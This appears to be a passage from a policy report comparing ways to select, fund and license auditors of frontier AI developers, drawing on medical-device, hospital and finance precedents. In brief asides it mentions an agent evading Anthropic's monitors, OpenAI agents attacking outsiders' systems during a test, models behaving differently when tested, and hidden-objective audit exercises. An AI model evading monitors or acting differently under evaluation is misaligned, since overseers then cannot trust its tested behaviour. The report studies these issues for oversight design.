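In the EU, the manufacturer of a risky medical device hires a notified body, usually a private firm, to check the design and the factory and issue a certificate. The EU has no central agency like the FDA that approves devices. National authorities supervise the notified bodies, but a manufacturer can choose a notified body from any EU country and sell the device across the EU.

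The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved documents that described a medical-grade silicone gel. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that nobody had approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland didn't test the implants or examine purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel.

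Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. The French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check documents and quality procedures, not to search for fraud. In 2017, the EU's highest court largely accepted this reading of the old rules. It ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they did have to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, while a French appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021.

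PIP's payments may have made TÜV Rheinland less suspicious, but there is little public evidence that it knowingly ignored the fraud. The narrow scope of its checks is enough to explain the failure. A nonprofit that announced its visits and read only the documents PIP prepared would probably have missed the gel too.

### Stricter rules and too few inspectors

The EU replaced its device rules with a new regulation in 2017. It made several changes to the work of notified bodies:

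- Experts from the European Commission and other countries help assess each notified body before its national authority can approve it.
- Notified bodies must visit manufacturers at least once a year and make a surprise visit at least every five years.
- They must test samples from the production line or the market during surprise visits.
- A lead auditor should normally stay with a manufacturer for no more than three years in a row.
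- A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused.
- For some of the riskiest devices, a public panel of experts can comment on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, but it now has less opportunity to prepare for inspections or hide a refusal.

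Every notified body had to apply again under the stricter rules. Europe had about 80 in 2012, but only 20 had been approved when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by 2024, and doctors warned that hospitals might lose devices they needed, especially for children. In 2023, the EU extended the old certificates for most existing devices to 2027 or 2028, provided manufacturers met certain conditions, to give them more time to get new ones.

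A government that introduces accreditation for AI auditors could make the same mistake. Six frontier developers need far fewer auditors than Europe's device industry, but only a handful of organisations can do the work. If none of them qualified in time, the government would have to delay the audit requirement or accept weaker auditors. It could reduce this risk by accrediting auditors before it makes audits compulsory.

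### Is a nonprofit inspector stricter?

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most American hospitals, is a good test of whether nonprofit status makes an inspector strict. Doctors' and hospitals' associations founded it in 1951. To receive money from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, a hospital must meet federal safety conditions. It can show that it meets them by paying the Joint Commission or another approved accreditor to inspect it, or by having state inspectors visit for free.

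GAO compared the two kinds of inspection in a 2004 report. State inspectors had re-examined 500 hospitals soon after the Joint Commission's visits and found serious deficiencies in 157. The Joint Commission had missed the problems at 123 of these, or 78%. Any deficiencies that appeared between the visits seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Joint Commission has no shareholders, but it depends on fees from hospitals that can leave, and the hospitals' association helps choose its board. Its affiliate also sells hospitals advice on how to improve.

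Since then, the Joint Commission has started making its regular visits without warning (2006), and Congress has ended its special legal status (2008), which gave the government more power over it.

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared more than 4 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that state agencies inspected. The difference did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer of these patients, but death rates after surgery were the same in both groups. Patients rated their experience slightly better at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals choose their inspector, so these small differences may have causes other than the type of inspection.

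The researchers also found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals that the Joint Commission accredited and those that chose its competitors, which include the commercial firm DNV. This suggests that an inspector's legal form matters little. It is some of the most direct evidence available on the question, but it is still indirect, because a patient's survival depends on far more than who inspects the hospital.

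Inspections can change behaviour for a short time. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found that 7.03% of Medicare patients admitted during the week of a surprise Joint Commission inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the weeks before and after. The effect was larger at major teaching hospitals. Staff may have been more careful while inspectors were present, in which case the inspectors learned less about how the hospitals run on an ordinary day.

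### What AI could borrow

The most useful part of the drug system is that a public agency judges privately gathered data. AI developers could keep paying commercial evaluators to run most tests, as drug sponsors pay contract research organizations, but the evaluators would send the full records to a government institute as well as to the developer. The institute could rerun a sample of the tests and compare an evaluator's work for different clients. It would need the power to reject bad tests and delay a release until someone repeated them, because otherwise a developer would lose little by hiring a careless evaluator.

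Registered test plans would be easy to adopt. An evaluator could file its main tests, and the scores that would count as dangerous, with a public body before it sees the model. The body could keep the plan secret until the tests were over so the developer couldn't train the model to pass. Evaluators would still need freedom to explore, since nobody could have planned for everything METR found in the Hugging Face transcripts. They would only have to say which findings came from the original plan and which came later.

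Independent re-analysis would require developers to share complete records with a second team, under the security rules that bind the first. A nonprofit with public or charitable funding would suit this work, because few clients would pay for a second opinion that might contradict the first.

Governments could also adapt GAO's undercover test by giving evaluators a model with a planted flaw. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had only ordinary customer access and couldn't see the model's internals or training data, failed. Regular tests like this would measure evaluators' skill directly, which nobody has managed to do for ethics boards.

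Other parts of medicine would be much harder to copy. A developer can change a model, its tools or its safeguards within days, whereas a pill keeps the same ingredients after approval. The FDA's standard review takes about ten months once it accepts an application, and many AI models would be out of date by then. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do, so a well-run drug trial is a better guide to ordinary use than a test of such a model.

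Drug trials expose a limited number of volunteers who have agreed to the risk, and researchers can stop the trial if too many fall ill. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of people who had not agreed to any risk. An ethics board for dangerous AI tests would therefore have to consider the risk to outsiders as well as participants, and check the containment before the test began.

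## Rules for choosing, paying and licensing AI auditors

In 2026, American lawmakers began to decide who may audit AI developers and what should happen after a bad report. So far, all the rules let developers choose their own auditors, and developers normally pay for the audits. The rules differ much more on the other questions. The table covers those that most directly affect frontier developers. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to judge whether a developer manages its risks adequately.

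| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Bill in Congress | Bill in Congress | Voluntary; published in 2025 | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Department | Nobody | Nobody |
| What it may see | Unredacted materials | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | The model, with information and time suited to the test | Left to each contract |
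| Who receives the report | The developer, then officials and the public with redactions | The developer, then officials and the public with redactions | The Commerce Department and the developer together; the public with redactions | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | The developer, with a board committee overseeing its response |
| What follows a bad finding | A possible lawsuit and fine | Fines of up to $1 million a day | The developer must respond; Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | The European Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or fine the developer | No penalty |

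### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California and New York already make large developers publish safety information and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

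The law sets these conditions for the auditor:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.
- The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards.
- It must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.
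- Its report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

A developer therefore can't buy a stake in its auditor or promise a bonus for a clean report. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois doesn't require developers to change auditors after a few years or to explain why they dropped one.

The auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework and the law require, but not whether the framework is strict enough. A company with a vague framework could pass every year. The law gives the auditor a right to "materials" without mentioning interviews or computer systems. That omission could matter a lot, since documents alone might not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's monitoring that METR found by attacking the monitors.

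The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials have no clear right to the unredacted report. Another clause exempts any unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the officials to obtain some.

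A bad report has no automatic consequence, and the law gives Illinois no power to stop a release. The attorney general can sue a developer that violated its own framework for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Which evaluators would qualify in Illinois?

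A developer choosing its auditor for 2028 might consider METR, Apollo Research, a large accounting firm and the company that sells it monitoring software. Which of them it may hire depends mostly on what "financial interest" means, which the Illinois law doesn't define. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, treats payment for the audit as the only financial interest the law allows. A court might instead decide that the term covers only shares, loans and similar stakes. This narrower meaning is plausible because federal rules for auditors of public companies treat such stakes separately from business relationships and other services.

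| Candidate | If only shares, loans and similar stakes count | If all money beyond the audit fee counts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Probably qualifies | Free computing for other research might disqualify it |
| Apollo Research | Probably qualifies | Can't also sell the developer tests or software |
| Accounting firm | Qualifies if it has no stake and hires technical experts | Can't also consult for the developer or resell its models |
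| Monitoring company | Passes this clause, but auditing standards probably rule it out | Doesn't qualify |

METR already refuses fees from AI companies, which is more than Illinois requires. The main doubt about its independence is that it uses companies' models for free in research outside the audit, though donations could pay for that use instead. METR has technical expertise but little experience with formal compliance audits, so it might need to partner with an accounting firm. Donors might also reasonably ask why they should pay for an audit that a company with more than $500 million in revenue must buy by law.

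Apollo could charge for the audit, and its conflict-of-interest policy already fits the Illinois rules on investments and payment. But if the law forbids all other payments, Apollo would have to choose between auditing OpenAI and testing OpenAI's models for a fee. It might choose the testing, since it has already tested many of those models.

An accounting firm knows how to check an organisation against written rules. It could hire contractors with the technical expertise it lacks, since Illinois counts their experience. But some large accounting firms also sell AI products. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. A firm that earns money from selling OpenAI's products would struggle to show that it has no financial interest in OpenAI.

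To audit the developer, the monitoring company would have to assess internal controls that include software it sold. Even if that sale isn't a financial interest, judging its own work would conflict with the independence that auditing standards generally require. If the developer had bought a competitor's monitor instead, the company might be biased against it.

Nobody in the Illinois government approves an auditor in advance. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the state has no licence or registry for these auditors and no board to discipline them. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would probably benefit from a formal profession, but they are right that Illinois lacks these controls. They overstate the law when they suggest that it forbids auditors from having research relationships with developers,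 because it mentions only financial interests. Unless the legislature defines "financial interests" before 2028, developers may learn what the term means only when the attorney general sues one of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill could prevent Illinois's audits from ever starting. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with support from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, and it targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Illinois would accept audits under a federal law in place of its own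 if the federal requirements were at least equivalent.

The bill would require an annual compliance audit of any "large" developer, defined as one with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. The audit provisions copy most of the Illinois clauses but add access to staff and systems. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO.

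The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and handling of risk are adequate. Under the introduced bill, verification is closer to a review of the whole company, which may include tests of its models, than to a crash test. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes the crash-test comparison, but it discusses an earlier draft.

"Adequate" here means that the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. An IVO would therefore have to estimate the benefits too, which neither METR nor Apollo specialises in. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use that forecast to justify a large risk to people who never agreed to bear it.

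The Commerce Department would license IVOs, and each applicant would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the details to regulations. A strict definition of independence would exclude an evaluator that depends on developers' fees, and might also exclude an IVO whose only income comes from the developers it verifies. The regulations would need to explain how an organisation can charge developers for verification and still count as independent.

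The reporting rules are stronger than those in Illinois. An IVO would report at least every six months, and the Commerce Department would receive each report when the developer does. The developer would have two weeks to describe how it will respond, and the IVO would have another week to say whether that response is enough. The department could also demand an extra assessment and overrule excessive redactions. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model.

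The bill leaves a large gap between a written response and an emergency suspension. It penalizes developers that withhold access or fail to reply, but doesn't itself penalize them for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. The department might be able to close part of this gap, since its regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory.

An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient fix. This makes a lenient report riskier for the IVO. But the bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where someone can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small evaluators might refuse the work without this protection, but it leaves the department as almost the only check on careless work.

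The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the department licenses one that has room for a client. This should only partly prevent a shortage like the EU's shortage of notified bodies, because a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. The bill doesn't require it to check whether the IVOs' judgements are accurate. The GAO could count licences and trace funding without noticing bad assessments, much as regulators of ethics boards inspected paperwork without measuring how well the boards protected volunteers.

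### Connecticut, California and the EU

Some states prefer to reward companies that volunteer for verification. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a multiyear pilot, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them from liability.

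According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, the nonprofit Fathom, which promotes such laws, wants courts to presume that a verified company met a heightened standard of care unless someone proves otherwise. That would make an injured person's case harder to win. A cap of five verifiers limits shopping around, but a company refused by one could still try the other four. Connecticut could discourage this by making companies disclose earlier refusals, as the EU requires of device makers.

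California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed in 2026. Weil objects that such protection encourages developers to do only what certification requires, even if another measure would reduce more risk for the same money. He expects more bills like it, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

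The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be at least as safe, and when a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

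That second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but a developer could advertise terms that no good evaluator would accept. Evaluators could help regulators spot this by publishing which offers they turned down and why. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the AI Act.

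### The White House deadline

The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Stan lists the dates that the six companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and each company also aims for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

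The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by learning how a company works or by testing its models, but it can't judge whether the company meets standards that don't exist yet. Each company also writes its own standards, so six auditors could each reach a favourable conclusion using a different standard. A short common standard in January would fix this with little effort.

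### Competing licensed verifiers

IVOs come from a proposal to let private organisations do much of a regulator's work. Weil traces it to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls the idea "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. The government would set safety outcomes, license several verifiers and let them compete on methods and cost. In Ball's version, developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their users' misuse of AI.

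The best argument for this design is that AI changes faster than legislation. A verifier can replace an outdated test within weeks, and if several verifiers use different methods, everyone can learn which work. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argue for licensed verifiers in Fortune (2026). They point out that Boeing wouldn't be the only one to decide whether a damaged plane could fly. Boeing is an awkward example, though, because the FAA let a unit inside the company approve the software that later caused two crashes.

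Weil mainly objects that verifiers will compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. He adds that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would have less need to outsource the work. This second argument is too strong, because checking a sample takes far fewer experts than doing every assessment. In Gujarat, rechecking a fifth of the readings was one of several changes that together made auditors far more honest.

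A shortage of verifiers may be a greater danger. If only three organisations can assess a frontier developer, revoking one licence could leave a company with no verifier to hire. The verifiers would know that a regulator might accept mediocre work to avoid this.

Nonprofits could apply for licences themselves. The FRONTIER Act would also let a licensed verifier subcontract specialised work, so SecureBio might assess biological risks while a larger firm handled the rest. The subcontractor would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier. Other nonprofits could stay outside the scheme and repeat some of the verifiers' public tests, since licensed verifiers have little reason to expose mistakes in their own or each other's work.

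### Mandatory insurance

Weil would rather have AI risks assessed by someone who loses money when the assessment is wrong. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurers would assess their risks or hire evaluators to do it. Insurers would have to pay the resulting claims if they underestimated the risk and would lose customers if they overestimated it. They could also monitor a developer throughout the policy and refuse to renew it unless the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay claims, neither of which requires much knowledge of AI.

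This works only for losses that insurers can afford, as Weil acknowledges. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large, and its developer has $10 billion of cover. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would save society $800 million a year on average but save the insurer only $500,000, so the premium would barely reflect the danger that frontier evaluators worry about most.

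For these extreme risks, Weil also suggests that developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes, as American nuclear operators do, and that the government cover part of the loss. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, and insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. He argues that the ordinary precautions insurers demand, such as better containment during tests, would reduce the extreme risks too. That is plausible for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but less convincing for a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because the insurer would get no warning from small claims.

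A more immediate problem, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the controls they promised. So insurers can't tell whether companies take more risks once insured, or whether the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy coverage. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never learned to verify their customers' security properly.

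This problem seems easier to solve for a handful of frontier developers than for thousands of businesses that use AI. An insurer could make access a condition of the policy, and compulsory insurance would keep risky developers in the same market as careful ones. Evaluators would still have to do the inspections, so insurance would create demand for their work.

Some supporters of insurance would profit from it. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a favourable article by an employee of AIUC, which helps insurers price AI risk, as do competing start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo. The writer discloses the job and admits that verification could turn into "box-ticking exercises" or insurers might simply help customers avoid liability. The biography of Weil, a law professor, lists no job at an insurer.

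Car insurance offers a model for nonprofit AI testing. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for accidents. Insurers could fund a similar nonprofit for AI, which could publish safety comparisons that developers would not pay for. Donors or governments would still have to fund research on catastrophes too large to insure.

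### A pooled fund

Under another design, developers still pay for audits but don't choose the auditor. It has a precedent in Germany, where boiler owners in Mannheim formed an association in 1866 to inspect one another's equipment, a year after a boiler exploded at a brewery there. Similar associations followed, and Prussia soon exempted their members from state inspections. These associations grew into today's TÜV organisations, including TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's implants. The modern companies charge their clients directly, so the early associations are the better model.

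An AI fund could collect a fixed share of each developer's AI spending, then assign and pay the developer's evaluator. At a rate of 0.5%, a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would contribute about $17 million a year, and six such developers would raise about $100 million a year. That is many times the $13 million that AVERI wants for two years of work. An evaluator that criticised a developer would keep its income, though it would still need that developer to give it access.

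The boiler owners had a strong reason to want strict inspections, because an explosion could destroy their factory and kill their workers. Much of the harm from a rogue AI agent would fall on outsiders, so developers might prefer a small fund that assigns friendly evaluators. The law would have to make payment compulsory and keep the developers' representatives out of decisions about budgets and assignments. Otherwise an evaluator could safely criticise one company but not the whole industry.

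Illinois is already partway to the Gujarat scheme because it will divide the cost of administering its law among the large developers. It would get much closer if the legislature added the auditors' fees to that shared cost and let a state agency assign the auditors.

A nonprofit could accept money from such a fund without depending on any one company. METR would have to decide whether a compulsory levy counts as money from AI companies under its policy, but it already takes payment from a regulator. A nonprofit could also manage the fund, as long as it didn't compete for the assignments.

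### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the AI industry. One possible model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a member-funded nonprofit that American securities brokers must join if they deal with the public. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

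Developers understand their systems better than anyone else, and their engineers could update a technical standard faster than a legislature could. A common standard would also give the auditors hired under the White House accord criteria to audit against. The Frontier Model Forum could be a starting point, as it already brings developers together to write guidance.

But Google DeepMind would be helping to write rules for itself and its competitors. The largest developers could set a low standard, or one too expensive for smaller companies to meet. Government supervision of such a body doesn't prevent every failure, either. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008.

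Much of the danger would come from a standards body without such supervision. If membership were voluntary, a developer facing expulsion could leave. Nonprofits could provide independent experts for the body's committees and write tests for the body to adopt. At least some nonprofits should refuse to join, so that someone with technical knowledge can say when the standard is too weak.

### Accreditation

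Any of these designs could include accreditation, in which an outside body checks an auditor's competence and independence. Desai, whose firm would gain from an accreditation requirement, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work. She argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance firms understand controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Accreditation could require both groups to demonstrate their competence.

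Malackowski and Malackowski place this in a historical pattern in which people first learned to grade grain or test electrical goods, and a profession then grew up around the measurements. If they are right about the order, formal accreditation for frontier AI may be premature, because nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model is hiding its aims, and accrediting auditors won't change that.

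In January 2025, Desai's firm, Schellman, certified that Anthropic's system for managing AI met an international standard, ISO 42001. Existing accreditation of this kind provides useful evidence about a company's procedures, but it isn't designed to reveal whether an agent can evade a particular monitor. METR later found that an agent could evade one at Anthropic.

Strict requirements could exclude small organisations that have the right skills but can't afford the paperwork. A government could reduce this problem by accrediting auditors for particular tasks. An accounting firm might qualify to check release records and security procedures, while an evaluator would have to pass an exam by finding flaws that officials had planted in a model. Nonprofits that don't seek accreditation could still write these exams and publish the results, including the names of accredited firms that fail.
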